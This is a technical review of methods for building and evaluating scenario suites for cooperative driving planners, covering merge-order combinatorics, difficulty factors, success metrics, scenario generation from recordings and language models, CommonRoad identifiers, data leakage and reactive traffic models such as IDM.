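*A Grouping Based Cooperative Driving Strategy for CAVs Merging Problems* (Xu, Feng and colleagues, 2018) studies a merge of two single lanes. Cars in the same lane can't swap places, which rules out most of the orders in which the cars could pass through the merge. With n₁ cars in one lane and n₂ in the other, (n₁ + n₂)! / (n₁! · n₂!) orders remain. Three cars in one lane and one in the other have 4 possible orders instead of 24, and two lanes of four cars have 70 instead of 40,320. Even so, checking every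 order works well only below about 12 vehicles.

The number of possible crossing orders rises faster at a crossroads because more lanes meet there. *Cooperative Driving at Unsignalized Intersections Using Tree Search* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) calculated the total delay for every valid order of 20 vehicles on four single-lane approaches, nearly 10 billion orders in all. The order found by tree search ranked 648th. The order given by the simple first-in-first-out rule ranked about 4.6 billionth, near the middle.

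The best order can sometimes be found in practical time even with many vehicles. *Optimal Cooperative Driving at Signal-Free Intersections with Polynomial-Time Complexity* (2021) presents a method that models which vehicles conflict and searches a much smaller set of states. Its computing time grows polynomially with the number of vehicles rather than exponentially.

### Vehicles under test, background vehicles and conflicts

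The eight vehicles in a paper's "eight-vehicle scenario" may all be under test, or some may be background traffic. Neither way of counting gives the number of vehicles that get in one another's way.

A scenario's vehicle count may cover only the vehicles the planner controls or also the human-driven traffic around them, so readers need to know which vehicles a range such as InterDrive's two to eight includes. *V-STC* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a method for planning several vehicles' paths together, lists four vehicles in its lane-change results but leaves out the three human-driven cars on the same road. *CoopDistill* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a planner that adds learned corrections to a game-theoretic one, includes both kinds in its six to twelve vehicles per scene. In its eight-vehicle merge with a CAV share of 25%, the planner controls two cars and the other six are background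 traffic.

Replacing background vehicles with vehicles under test can raise or lower the success rate. In *Toward Cooperative Driving in Mixed Traffic* (2026), five of the seven methods succeeded less often as the CAV share rose, and the other two succeeded more often.

A scenario can have far fewer conflicts than pairs of vehicles, as the starting positions in Liu and colleagues' intersection scenario show. The six automated cars under test start at 10 m/s, four on one road and two on the other, each in its own lane. They form 15 pairs, but only 8 pairs have paths that cross. If all six cars held their speed, the two cars in 5 of those pairs would reach their crossing point within a second of each other, so about five conflicts need attention.

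Fang and colleagues keep an intersection scene only if vehicles arrive from at least three directions and at least five pairs of vehicles have conflicting routes, two of them involving a CAV. They also measure interaction by counting how many other vehicles would occupy part of each vehicle's path at about the same time, then averaging these counts over the scene.

They used this measure to divide 48 intersection scenes into three groups of 16, and compared versions of their planner trained with and without extra practice on hard cases. The extra practice led to one more success in the group with the least interaction, two more in the middle group and five more in the group with the most. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a suite with little interaction would have shown almost no difference between the two versions.

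### Road length and spacing

The same number of cars can make an easy or a hard scenario, depending on how far apart they are. In the merging model of Xu and colleagues, cars from different lanes must enter the merging area at least 2 seconds apart, and cars from the same lane at least 1.5 seconds apart. So a car from the ramp needs a gap of 4 seconds between two main-lane cars. At 10 m/s, the model's top speed, this gap is 40 metres.

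Reducing the spacing between main-lane cars increases the number that have to cooperate in a merge, even when the total number of cars stays the same. At 50 metres apart, none has to cooperate, because the ramp car can fit into any gap by adjusting only its own speed. At 30 metres, the gap is 3 seconds, so the car behind it has to arrive one second later to make room. The next car back still has enough room and does not have to adjust. At 15 metres, the gap is only 1.5 seconds, so the car behind it has to arrive 2.5 seconds later, and so does every car following it at that distance.

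Road length determines how gently vehicles can adjust their speed. A car travelling at 10 m/s that has to arrive one second later can slow to an average of 9.5 m/s over 200 metres, but over 50 metres it has to slow to an average of 8.3 m/s. Xu and colleagues give 50 to 200 metres as the usual length of the zone in which vehicles coordinate, so a scenario designer can change the difficulty considerably within the normal range.

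In scenarios with continuous arrivals, the arrival rate sets the spacing between vehicles. In a 2019 study of an intersection with three-lane approaches, Xu and colleagues compared first-in-first-out with tree search at three arrival rates, simulating 20 minutes at each rate.

| Cars per lane and hour | One car per lane every | Average delay, first-in-first-out | Average delay, tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
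| 150 | 24 s | 1.3 s | 0.4 s |
| 300 | 12 s | 39.8 s | 1.1 s |
| 450 | 8 s | 41.7 s | 4.9 s |

At the lowest rate, the two methods differ by less than a second. Doubling the traffic increases the difference to nearly 39 seconds. If a suite tested only the lowest rate, the passing order would seem to hardly matter.

Many suites change density and vehicle count together. The on-ramp study uses a fixed 520-metre road, with 12 starting points along the first 220 metres of the ramp and main lane. Its easy mode has one to three automated cars and as many human-driven ones, while its hard mode has four to six automated and three to five human-driven cars, which fill 7 to 11 of the 12 points. If a planner does worse in hard mode, the cause may be the number of cars it controls, the amount of other traffic or the shorter gaps. To separate these, a test designer can lengthen the road as the number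 of cars rises, or keep the number fixed and reduce the spacing.

### When every vehicle has to succeed

Many cooperative suites count a run as a success only if all the vehicles succeed. If each one succeeds with probability p and failures are independent, the probability that all n succeed is p^n. With p = 0.95, that is 90% for two vehicles, 81% for four and 66% for eight. The success rate falls by 24 points between two vehicles and eight, even though the planner is equally reliable for each vehicle. To reach 95% with eight vehicles, each vehicle would have to succeed 99.4% of the time.

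Failures in traffic are seldom independent. A collision usually involves two vehicles, and one stopped car can hold up everyone behind it. When failures happen together, fewer runs contain one, so the success rate is higher than p^n. Competition for space can push it below p^n. If two cars need the same gap and only one gets it, every run contains a failure, even though each car succeeds half the time.

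If each of n vehicles succeeds with probability p, the share of runs in which all of them succeed lies between 1 − n(1 − p), or zero if that is negative, and p, whatever the pattern of failures. It equals 1 − n(1 − p) when no two vehicles ever fail in the same run, and p when all of them always fail together.

| Vehicles, each succeeding 95% of the time | Lowest possible | If independent | Highest possible |
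|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 90% | 95% |
| 4 | 80% | 81% | 95% |
| 8 | 60% | 66% | 95% |

Fang and colleagues report both the share of vehicles that reach their destination and the share of runs that succeed, so their results can be used to check whether vehicles fail independently. In their eight-vehicle merge, the game-theoretic planner on which CoopDistill builds got 93.3% of vehicles through. If vehicles had failed independently, 57% of runs would have succeeded, but 86.9% did. In the failed runs, an average of about four of the eight vehicles never got through, so a typical failure was a blockage.

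Their success condition also covers vehicles that the planner doesn't control. A run fails if any human-driven car doesn't get through or if two of them collide. Adding background traffic can therefore lower a planner's score even if the planner drives no worse.

### Ceiling and floor effects

A scenario set has a ceiling effect when several planners reach the top score, and a floor effect when several score near zero. In both cases, the score can't rank them.

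Fang and colleagues ran seven planners in three environments. In each environment, each planner ran 120 cases at each of four CAV shares, for a total of 480 runs. Delay is the average time lost per vehicle, and a vehicle that never gets through counts as waiting until the time limit.

| Planner | Merging: success | Merging: delay | Roundabout: success | Intersection: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
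| First-come-first-served | 100% | 15.9 s | 47.9% | 60.0% |
| Auction for right of way | 100% | 15.9 s | 66.9% | 78.5% |
| Game-theoretic, fixed paths | 86.9% | 13.7 s | 71.7% | 86.9% |
| Bargaining with optimised paths | 90.2% | 16.8 s | 98.3% | 77.1% |
| MAPPO (learned) | 100% | 12.9 s | 97.1% | 78.5% |
| MADQN (learned) | 96.0% | 12.5 s | 98.1% | 74.8% |
| CoopDistill (partly learned) | 100% | 10.3 s | 98.8% | 89.0% |

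In merging, a first-come-first-served rule, an auction and two planners with learned parts all succeed every time, so they can't be ranked by success rate. They can still be ranked by delay, which is about a third lower with CoopDistill than with the first-come-first-served rule or the auction.

In the roundabout, the first-come-first-served rule fails in more than half the runs and the auction rule in a third. The best four planners succeed in nearly every run, and CoopDistill leads the bargaining planner by only two runs in 480. Only the intersection is hard enough to leave the strongest planners much room to differ, since none succeeds in more than 89% of runs there. The ranking also changes again. The game-theoretic planner, third from last in the roundabout, comes second, while the bargaining planner drops from second to fifth.

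Liu and colleagues' method and an earlier one also both avoid collisions in all three of Liu and colleagues' hand-made scenarios, so the comparison depends on time. At the intersection, the six cars finish in 4.6 to 5.9 seconds with the newer method and 8 seconds with the earlier one.

Raising the difficulty can also reverse a ranking. In the on-ramp study, the collision rates of five planners ranged from 0% to 8% in easy mode and from 0% to 52% in hard mode, where traffic is dense. MAPPO, a learned planner, had no collisions in easy mode but a collision rate of 34% in hard mode. MAACKTR, another learned planner, had the highest rate in easy mode, at 8%, but the second lowest in hard mode, at 18%.

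Floor effects are most likely when a run succeeds only if many vehicles all get through. Suppose one planner gets each vehicle through 70% of the time and another 60%. With eight vehicles and independent failures, all of them get through in 5.8% of the first planner's runs and 1.7% of the second's. In a suite of 50 scenarios, that is about three successes against one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The share of vehicles that get through would still separate the two planners.

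### Rating difficulty in advance: ISO 34505

An author can rate a scenario before any planner has driven in it. The international standard ISO 34505, *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2025), offers one set of criteria for this, including a scenario's frequency, criticality and complexity. It covers systems of Level 3 and higher, which drive by themselves at least under certain conditions.

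ISO defines complexity through "dimensionality factors", which are conditions that increase the number of parameter combinations that might affect the driving task. They fall into six groups: the road, infrastructure, temporary changes, objects, the environment and digital information. The number of moving road users, their types and their behaviour are in the objects group. For example, a two-lane highway with no other relevant traffic has low complexity, while a four-lane highway in the rain, with dense traffic that often changes speed and lane, has high complexity.

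Criticality reflects the number and weight of the risk factors. ISO suggests rating it with a weighted sum of the expected time to collision and the expected relative speed at impact. A shorter time has to raise the rating, so the time needs a negative weight. In the on-ramp merge used earlier, B is 60 metres behind A and closing at 60 km/h (16.7 m/s), so the time to collision is 3.6 seconds. In the two-car bottleneck with both cars driving at 10 m/s, the time to collision is 9.5 seconds and the relative speed is 20 m/s. The merge leaves less time, but a collision in the bottleneck would happen at a higher relative speed, so which scenario rates as more critical depends on the weights. The rating may also differ between automated driving systems, because they operate under different conditions.

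ISO describes how frequent a scenario is by its exposure, the probability that the scenario occurs. A concrete scenario with exact values for continuous quantities has a probability of zero, so a scenario designer has to estimate exposure for a range of values, as in a logical scenario.

These ratings help an author vary the scenarios, but they don't measure the need for cooperation. For example, four cars stopped at a crossroads, waiting for one another, have no relative speed and no expected collision, so the suggested sum would rate this deadlock as harmless. A cooperative suite therefore also needs a measure of interaction, such as the number of conflicting pairs of vehicles.

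### Piloting a suite

The actual difficulty shows only when planners drive the scenarios. A pilot needs at least one trivial planner, such as one that holds its speed or follows first-come-first-served, and one strong planner with plenty of computing time. Running both from the same starts sorts the scenarios into four groups:

| Trivial planner | Strong planner | What the author can do |
|---|---|---|
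| Succeeds | Succeeds | Keep a few as a basic check; reduce the spacing or add conflicts in the rest |
| Fails | Succeeds | Keep |
| Fails | Fails | Look for a solution by hand or with a longer search; remove the scenario if none exists |
| Succeeds | Fails | Check for a fault in the scenario; if there is none, keep it as a test for excessive caution |

*NAVSIM* (2024), a benchmark built from recorded human driving, shows how much the first group can hide differences in driving quality. On the unfiltered recordings, a trivial planner that kept a constant speed and heading scored 79%, against 91% for the human drivers. *NAVSIM* then removed scenes in which the trivial planner scored above 80%, along with scenes that had serious labelling errors. The trivial planner's score fell to 22% and the human score rose to 95%, which widened the gap from 12 to 73 points. The same kind of pilot would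 have revealed the ceiling effect in Fang and colleagues' merge, where first-come-first-served already succeeds every time.

Easy scenarios also dilute the differences among good planners. If two planners both solve 60 of 100 scenarios, and one solves 28 of the remaining 40 while the other solves 20, their success rates differ by 20 percentage points on those 40 but by only 8 overall. Reporting results by difficulty group avoids this and lets an author keep harder scenarios that today's planners mostly fail.

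Pilot results are useful only if the same scenarios are hard for other planners. *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026), which has 220 routes covering 44 types of situation, offers some evidence that they are. Across different families of planners, highway traffic and merging into slow traffic were generally easier, while roadworks, accident scenes and junctions without signals were generally hard. However, each type has only five routes, so the result on one route changes that type's success rate by 20 percentage points.

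The results of Fang and colleagues are less consistent across planners. First-come-first-served, the auction and the game-theoretic planner all did worse in the roundabout than at the intersection, while the other four did better. Someone who piloted with only one of these planners could misjudge which environment was harder, so it is safer to use two strong planners that work in different ways.

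Selecting scenarios by one planner's failures also puts that planner at a disadvantage. For most of their intersection tests, Fang and colleagues chose 120 layouts from 360 candidates. They aimed to include 24 that the game-theoretic planner had failed, and filled the rest of the set with those it had solved most slowly. The planner still came second, but its score and CoopDistill's lead over it depend partly on this selection. Selecting scenarios with planners that won't be ranked would be fairer.

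## Producing the scenarios: by hand, from recordings and by generation

The author of a suite can write its concrete scenarios by hand, extract them from recorded traffic or generate them with software. *Scenario Factory 2.0* (Finkeldei, Thees and colleagues, 2025) compares such methods by realism, variety and control. Recorded traffic is realistic, but the author can only choose from what was recorded. Generators trained on recordings also produce realistic traffic, but it is hard to make them produce a particular situation. Scenarios built from rules and specifications are easy to produce and control, but their traffic may be unrealistic.

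### By hand

The author first fixes the road layout, the vehicles' goals and the time limit, then sets a range for each starting position and speed, as in a logical scenario. A random number generator picks values from these ranges. The author discards starts that no planner could handle and stores the rest.

Sampling matters because researchers can tune a planner to a single starting condition without noticing. If the oncoming car in Kurzer and colleagues' two-car bottleneck always drove at 8 m/s, a planner that held 10 m/s and never gave way would reach the parked car first in every run. Sampling the oncoming speed uniformly between 5 and 17 m/s would reduce that to 5/12 of runs, or 42%.

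A small random sample can still miss a fault. If a planner fails on 5% of all possible starts, the probability that 20 random starts include no failures is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. With 60 starts, it falls to 5%.

Random starts also need a filter, because some put one car right behind a much slower one. Finkeldei and colleagues' software applies such a filter when it adds cars to simulated traffic. A car travelling at speed v must start at least v · 1 s + 3 m behind the car ahead. It must also be either no faster than that car or at least 5 seconds from hitting it. In the on-ramp example, B drives at 130 km/h and needs a gap of 39 metres. It has 60 metres but would reach A in 3.6 seconds, so the rule would reject this start if both cars were in the same lane. The rule suits background traffic, but applying it to the cars that are meant to conflict would remove many of the hard starts.

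Background traffic can also prevent the planned event. *LANTERN* (2026), a cooperative driving benchmark for vision-language models, clears a 25-metre stretch of the tested car's lane for its cut-in scenario. Otherwise an unrelated car ahead could make the tested car stop too early, or collide with the car meant to cut in. The rest of the traffic stays, and all compared conditions use the same route, weather and random seed.

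The main drawback of hand-made scenarios is the time they take to write, because each new layout needs its own ranges and checks. The most common defect is an implausible scene. For example, an author who samples speed and spacing separately will sometimes get a combination that drivers rarely produce. Adding conditions that link the two reduces this problem, but the author has to know which combinations are realistic.

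### From recordings: the method of Knies and Diermeyer

Knies and Diermeyer started from highD, a dataset of vehicle paths that a drone filmed over 420-metre stretches of German motorway at six locations. They used 981 minutes of recordings and proceeded as follows:

1. **Form groups.** They draw a line across the road near the start of the recorded stretch and take the next four vehicles, or fewer if fewer are in view. Whenever a new vehicle replaces one of the four, a new scenario begins.
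2. **Remove irrelevant groups.** They drop a group if its lowest time to collision exceeds the 20 seconds of the simulation, because no interaction is likely. They also drop groups with an average speed below 60 km/h, since four vehicles can't represent a traffic jam.
3. **Set goals.** Each vehicle gets a desired speed. For a vehicle with a free road ahead, this is its current speed. For a vehicle behind another, it is the highest speed it reached in the recording.
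4. **Simulate twice.** In the first run, the vehicles follow a standard driver model that keeps its distance and changes lanes when this pays off, but doesn't plan ahead. In the second, a central planner searches for the combination of actions with the lowest total cost for all vehicles.
5. **Compare costs.** The cost of a run covers unsafe gaps, energy lost in braking, time lost against the desired speed, and lane changes.

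Let c_i be the cost to vehicle i and C the total for all vehicles. The largest sacrifice that any vehicle makes in the cooperative run is

d = max_i (c_i,coop − c_i,ref)

and a scenario enters the catalogue if

d ≥ 0.1 and C_ref − C_coop ≥ d

The threshold of 0.1 is the cost of one lane change, which Knies and Diermeyer consider the smallest clearly cooperative action. Under the second condition, the other vehicles together must gain at least 2d, twice the helper's loss. The factor of two reflects an assumption about how much inconvenience the people in an automated vehicle would accept for others. No established value exists, so they chose the midpoint between accepting no extra cost and accepting any cost that brings an overall benefit.

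In their worked example, a small truck at 34 m/s comes up behind a car driving at 24 m/s. With the standard driver model, the truck changes lanes and brakes, which forces a fast car in the next lane to do the same. The total cost is 7.6. In the cooperative run, the slower car exceeds its desired speed so that the truck can change lanes without braking, and the total cost falls to 0.9. The slower car's sacrifice is at most 0.9 and the total saving is 6.7, so the scenario qualifies.

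| Road | Recording | Scenarios kept | Scenarios per minute | Mean cost, standard driver model | Mean cost, cooperative planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes | 192 min | 337 | 1.8 | 1.80 | 0.84 |
| Three lanes | 759 min | 1,902 | 2.5 | 1.04 | 0.48 |
| Three lanes with entrance lane | 30 min | 16 | 0.5 | 7.52 | 2.73 |
| All | 981 min | 2,255 | 2.3 | 1.20 | 0.55 |

Knies and Diermeyer labelled each scenario in the large catalogue with its main cooperative action, and in about 85% of them a vehicle moves to the right so that a faster one can pass. Only 16 scenarios involve an entrance lane, although these have by far the highest costs. In nine of them, the helping vehicle moves left to clear its lane, and in two it slows down to open a gap. A planner's average over the whole catalogue therefore depends very little on how well it merges.

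The selection also depends on the two driving models, the standard model and the central planner. The standard model sometimes braked at up to 9 m/s² and stopped at the end of the entrance lane instead of merging. A better standard model would make cooperation look less necessary. The central planner has seven actions per vehicle, so four vehicles have 7⁴ = 2,401 combinations at each step. When its search takes too long, it commits to the early part of the plan and searches only from there, so it may miss the best solution. As a result, some scenarios that need cooperation could be left out.

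The desired speeds are uncertain because each car is recorded only briefly. At 30 m/s, it crosses the recorded stretch in 14 seconds. A driver stuck behind a truck the whole way never reaches the speed he wants, so the method sets his desired speed too low and makes the scenario easier than the real situation was.

Extraction needs no manual work for each scenario, but it requires suitable recordings and the right to use them. Access to highD requires permission, so Knies and Diermeyer could not publish the scenarios they extracted. Instead, they published a program that extracts the same scenarios for anyone who has the dataset.

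### CommonRoad: one identifier for a whole experiment

Other researchers can repeat a test only if they know every detail of it, and papers rarely have room for them all. Althoff, Koschi and Manzinger, in *CommonRoad*, solve this with a short identifier that specifies the whole experiment. Each benchmark B has three parts:

B = M:C:S

M is the vehicle model, C the cost function and S the scenario.

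The vehicle model determines which movements are possible. The simplest, PM, treats the car as a point with limited acceleration and ignores its turning circle. KS adds steering, ST also adds tyre slip, and MB describes the body, suspension and tyres with 29 variables. When Althoff and colleagues drove three of these models through a curve, all starting at 15 m/s, KS took the tightest line because its tyres don't slip. A path that just clears an obstacle with KS might therefore hit it with MB.

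The cost function scores a solution by a weighted sum of terms such as travel time, acceleration, steering and distance from the lane centre. JB1 counts only travel time, while SA1 penalises steering and closeness to obstacles. Two planners that run the same scenario with different cost functions are therefore solving different problems.

A scenario is a file containing the road network, the obstacles and their movements, and at least one planning problem. A planning problem consists of a vehicle's starting state and a goal region, such as a lane it must reach within a certain time.

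CommonRoad's software uses C-USA_US101-33_2_T-1 as an example scenario identifier. With the vehicle model, cost function and file format that CommonRoad prescribes for uploaded solutions, the full identifier would be KS1:TR1:C-USA_US101-33_2_T-1:2020a.

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| KS1 | Vehicle model KS with the dimensions and limits of a Ford Escort |
| TR1 | Cost function |
| C- | The scenario contains several planning problems |
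| USA | Country |
| US101-33 | Map number 33 of the US 101 highway |
| 2 | Second set of starting states on this map |
| T | Other traffic follows given paths; I would mean that it reacts |
| 1 | First version of the other traffic's movements |
| 2020a | Version of the file format |

A cooperative benchmark can list a separate model and cost function for each controlled vehicle. In benchmark [PM1,PM3,ST2]:[JB1,JB1,SA1]:C-OV011, the first two vehicles minimise travel time and the third avoids steering and obstacles. A single model or cost function in the identifier applies to all controlled vehicles.

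In CommonRoad, the prefix C- marks a scenario with several planning problems, whether or not the vehicles need one another's help. It would apply to three cars on separate roads but not to a merge with one planning problem and reactive traffic, even if another driver had to make room. Anyone assembling a cooperative suite from CommonRoad still has to check each scenario for conflicts.

Researchers who change a component put M- in front of its name, and those who use their own component write IND. The identifier then no longer defines the experiment, and the paper has to describe the change. Typos in identifiers can also cause errors. In *Typo in scenario id "ZAM_Ramp-1_1-T-1"?*, forum user ge86sug reported a ramp scenario with a hyphen where an underscore belonged. The software read the name as ZAM_ZAMRamp11T1-1, which led to unnoticed errors when many scenarios ran in one batch. Comparing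 the loaded scenarios with the intended list would catch this.

### Generation with a language model: MDrive

Coscoy and colleagues produced 100 of MDrive's scenarios with a language model, ten in each of ten categories. The user chooses a category and a random seed. The model then follows written instructions and examples from experts to write a structured description of the road layout, the road users and how they should behave. The software uses fixed rules to check the proposal in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and saves the result as ready-to-run files. The process has ten stages, and the user can stop after any of them.

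*An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026) uses a similar structured description, which gives the type of road and the vehicles' positions relative to one another. Templates turn this description into a program for CARLA, so the language model doesn't have to supply exact coordinates.

Once such a pipeline exists, new scenes take little effort to produce, and most of the remaining work is checking them. Fixed rules can, for instance, reject a scene in which two cars start out overlapping, but a scene that passes may still not require the vehicles to cooperate.

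The planned event may also fail to happen. *Traffic Scenario Orchestration from Language via Constraint Satisfaction* (2026) defines the generator's task as producing a course of events that passes a test for matching the description. The generator doesn't control the vehicle under test, so the other vehicles have to anticipate and react to it. If a description calls for two cars to reach a merge together and the tested car brakes early, the other car has to slow down as well, or there is no conflict. A scene that passed the test with one planner may therefore need to be checked again with another.

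Switching off messages shows whether a generated scene needs them. *LAST-V2X* (2026), which also turns written prompts into scenarios, includes a test with three cars in a row. The first car brakes hard, but the third is outside its radio range and cannot see it past the second. When the second car relayed the warning, the third braked after 1.49 seconds, and none of ten runs ended in a collision. Without the relay, it braked after 3.52 seconds, and seven of ten runs ended in a collision. The scene clearly tests the value of a relayed warning, but not whether vehicles can agree on who goes first.

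### Turning V2X recordings into simulated scenes

Coscoy and colleagues built MDrive's V2XPnP set from recorded drives. Their software converts the labelled paths of all road users to the coordinates of a digital copy of the same roads in CARLA, then snaps each path to the copy's lane graph, which records where the lanes run and how they connect. In the finished scenarios, the surrounding traffic can react to the vehicles under test.

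Snapping corrects small position errors that might otherwise put a car on the pavement or in the wrong lane. It can also remove sideways movements that matter for cooperation. A driver who drifts towards the lane marking hints to others that a lane change is coming. Two drivers who meet at a narrowing and each move half a metre to the right gain a metre of clearance. If the software puts both cars back on their lane centres, that metre disappears, and one car may have to wait where the real drivers passed each other. The loss is smaller if the converter stores each car's distance from the lane centre.

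Knies and Diermeyer's simulation doesn't model a vehicle's sideways position within its lane. A car changing lanes occupies both lanes for 4 seconds, and a truck for 6. This is adequate for finding gaps on a motorway, but it couldn't represent a bottleneck where an oncoming car makes room by shifting less than a full lane.

At 10 m/s, a 5-metre error in a car's position along the road shifts its arrival at a narrow point by half a second, which can change who goes first if two cars arrive almost together. A scenario author can find such cases by playing back the fitted paths before adding reactive traffic, then comparing the passing order and smallest gaps with those in the recording.

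Recordings also end before most drivers reach their destinations. When Finkeldei and colleagues re-simulate recorded traffic, they extend unfinished routes at random to the edge of the map. This keeps cars from vanishing mid-road, but a car that was about to take an exit may now stay on the motorway and compete for a gap it would not have needed.

### Representative or difficult

Because most recorded traffic is uneventful, Althoff and colleagues combine recorded scenarios with hand-made dangerous ones. However, a planner's success rate on selected hard cases doesn't predict how often it would succeed on the road.

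*CoSel* presents a difficult "stress test" in which information from other vehicles or roadside units is decisive. When a pedestrian starts walking towards the tested car's path, the car is typically 12 metres from the crossing point, compared with 20 metres in MDrive and 35 metres in V2Xverse-85. The stress test helps show whether a system uses shared information, but it exaggerates how often that information would matter in the other two suites.

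An author can keep hard scenarios and still estimate everyday performance by weighting the results. If type k makes up a share w_k of real situations and the planner succeeds in a share p_k of them, its expected success rate is Σ w_k p_k. The weights are hard to find. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) uses a list of 37 pre-crash types from the US road safety agency NHTSA, and the list gives each type's share of crashes. These shares are suitable weights for a collision test but less suitable for a test of cooperation, because the list leaves out missed merges and deadlocks that end without a crash.

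Weighting by frequency can also hide an important weakness. If a planner solved 99% of the scenarios in Knies and Diermeyer's catalogue that have no entrance lane, but only half of the 16 that have one, its overall success rate would still be almost 99%. Separate results for each type of road would reveal the problem.

Even realistic scenarios may differ from those automated vehicles will face, because a planner that looks further ahead might avoid situations that human drivers got into. Knies and Diermeyer reply that every situation results from the actions of all the vehicles involved, most of which will have human drivers for some time. Their argument is weaker for suites in which every vehicle is automated.

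### Near-duplicates and leakage

Two scenarios are near-duplicates if they are so similar that a planner's result in one almost determines its result in the other. Ten such scenarios provide little more evidence than one. Knies and Diermeyer's first step can easily produce near-duplicates. It starts a new group as soon as one vehicle changes, so consecutive groups can share three of their four vehicles. Knies and Diermeyer leave the task of removing similar scenarios to future work.

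Generators can also produce repetitive scenarios, especially when they work from similar sources. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) reduces this risk by sorting crash reports into 20 clusters by their text and details, then using the clusters to select varied reports. However, similar wording doesn't guarantee similar traffic. In the two-car bottleneck, a 1 m/s change in the oncoming car's speed can change which car should go first, while a change of paint or weather may make no difference to a planner that receives exact positions. A filter for cooperative scenarios should therefore compare starting states and passing orders as well as descriptions.

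Near-duplicates do more harm when they are split between the tuning and test sets. This is a form of leakage, in which information about the test reaches the planner or its developers beforehand. Suppose each scenario shares vehicles with the one before it and the one after it, and an author randomly assigns 80% of scenarios to tuning and 20% to testing. About 4% of test scenarios will then have both neighbours in the test set, and the other 96% will have at least one in the tuning set. The author can avoid this by assigning whole recordings, or preferably whole locations, to one set or the other.

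Generated scenarios need a similar separation between training and test scenes. New random seeds produce new scenes, but if a planner was trained on scenes from the same generator, its training has already covered the generator's categories, road features and recurring patterns. A stricter test would keep entire categories or maps out of training.

Researchers can also cause leakage themselves. If they run the test set after every change and keep the changes that help, they are tuning on it, even if the planner never trains on it. *CoSel* guards against this by choosing no parameters on the stress test. Coscoy and colleagues label the InterDrive scenarios in MDrive an "in-domain reference", which lets readers compare results on familiar scenarios with results on newer ones. A planner that does much better on InterDrive may have benefited from earlier tuning, although the newer scenarios may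 also be harder.

### From scenarios to test procedures: SAE J3252

SAE's *Process for Developing an Interoperable Cooperative Driving Use Case Test Framework* (J3252, 2023) describes how to develop test procedures for a cooperative driving feature, such as a negotiated merge. The procedures should be objective, repeatable and transparent, and allow collaborative testing.

Test developers start with the feature's functional and logical scenarios. They use these to draw diagrams of the vehicle and roadside systems, identify each system's interfaces, and list the equipment the test needs. They then add concrete scenarios, define the scope of the test and write the procedure. For the on-ramp merge, the interfaces would include the radio link between A and B, and the equipment might include a device that records their messages with exact times.

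Knies and Diermeyer apply similar criteria to simulation. They consider a test objective if the result doesn't depend on who runs it, so each of their scenarios fixes the road, the starting positions and speeds, and the duration. A simulation without outside influences is also repeatable. SAE's concern with interfaces adds a requirement that many simulated suites don't meet. Vehicles from different manufacturers must interpret a merge request the same way, and a suite that runs the same planner in every vehicle can't test whether they do.

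## Controlling the other traffic

A scenario file sets where every vehicle starts, but the vehicles that the planner doesn't control also have to be driven once the run begins. They can replay a recording, follow a rule-based or learned driver model, run more copies of the planner, or be driven by people. Each option can make a planner look better or worse than it is.

### Replayed recordings

In a replay, background vehicles repeat their recorded movements whatever the tested vehicle does. Every planner therefore meets the same real traffic, which is why *DriveE2E* (2025), a benchmark for end-to-end systems, uses replay. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) trains its model among reactive vehicles but tests it among replayed ones, so that errors in the traffic model can't affect the score.

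Replay becomes unrealistic when the tested vehicle yields and the recorded one didn't. Suppose a car drove through a narrowing at 10 m/s with another car 15 metres behind. A planner now takes the first car's place and brakes at 2 m/s² to let an oncoming car through. The replayed follower keeps driving at 10 m/s and hits the tested car 3.9 seconds after it starts braking, although a real driver would have slowed down.

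In *AETHER*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They ran four end-to-end planners in scenes reconstructed from real drives, first with replayed cars and then with reactive cars, which followed their recorded routes but braked when something blocked them. A collision didn't count as the planner's fault if its car was standing still or a faster vehicle hit it from behind. Collisions that weren't the planner's fault ended 195 of 656 episodes with replayed traffic, but only 9 with reactive traffic. Only 6% of the replay collisions followed hard braking by the tested car. Collisions that were the planner's fault rose from 113 with replayed traffic to 139 with reactive traffic, a difference that could be due to chance.

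The four planners ranked in the same order with both kinds of traffic, although planners next to each other in the ranking were too close to tell apart. Replay may be a bigger problem in a cooperative suite, where a good planner often has to slow down for others.

Replay can also make a merge too easy. If a recorded driver opened a gap for a merging car, the same gap opens in every run, even if the planner did nothing to obtain it.

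### Rule-based car following

The most common reactive model is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000) presented in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*. They designed it to reproduce traffic jams on German motorways and left out lane changes. It computes a car's acceleration from its own speed v, the gap s to the car ahead, and the speed difference Δv between the two:

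dv/dt = a · [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²]

s\* = s₀ + v·T + v·Δv / (2√(a·b))

Here v₀ is the driver's desired speed, a the maximum acceleration and b a comfortable braking rate. The desired gap s\* is the sum of the distance s₀ kept in standing traffic, the distance driven during a time gap T, and an extra distance when approaching a slower car. The exponent δ sets how acceleration decreases as the car nears its desired speed, and Treiber and colleagues use δ = 4.

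In the on-ramp merge, B drives at its desired speed of 130 km/h (36.1 m/s). Until A changes lanes, B has no car ahead, so the last term is zero and B's acceleration is zero too. A then enters 60 metres ahead at 70 km/h, which makes Δv 16.7 m/s. With a = 1 m/s², b = 2 m/s², T = 1 s and s₀ = 2 m, the desired gap is 2 + 36 + 213 = 251 metres, and

dv/dt = 1 · [1 − 1 − (251/60)²] = −17.5 m/s²

This is roughly twice what tyres can deliver on a dry road, so the simulator has to cap it. Steady braking at 2.3 m/s² would have been just enough to prevent a collision.

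Because B brakes so hard and reacts instantly, aggressive merges succeed. With a cap of 8 m/s², B gets only 17 metres closer before matching A's speed, so A could cut in 20 metres ahead of B without a collision. A human driver with a reaction time of one second would get 17 metres closer before starting to brake, and would hit A. If a suite counts only collisions, almost any merge passes in IDM traffic.

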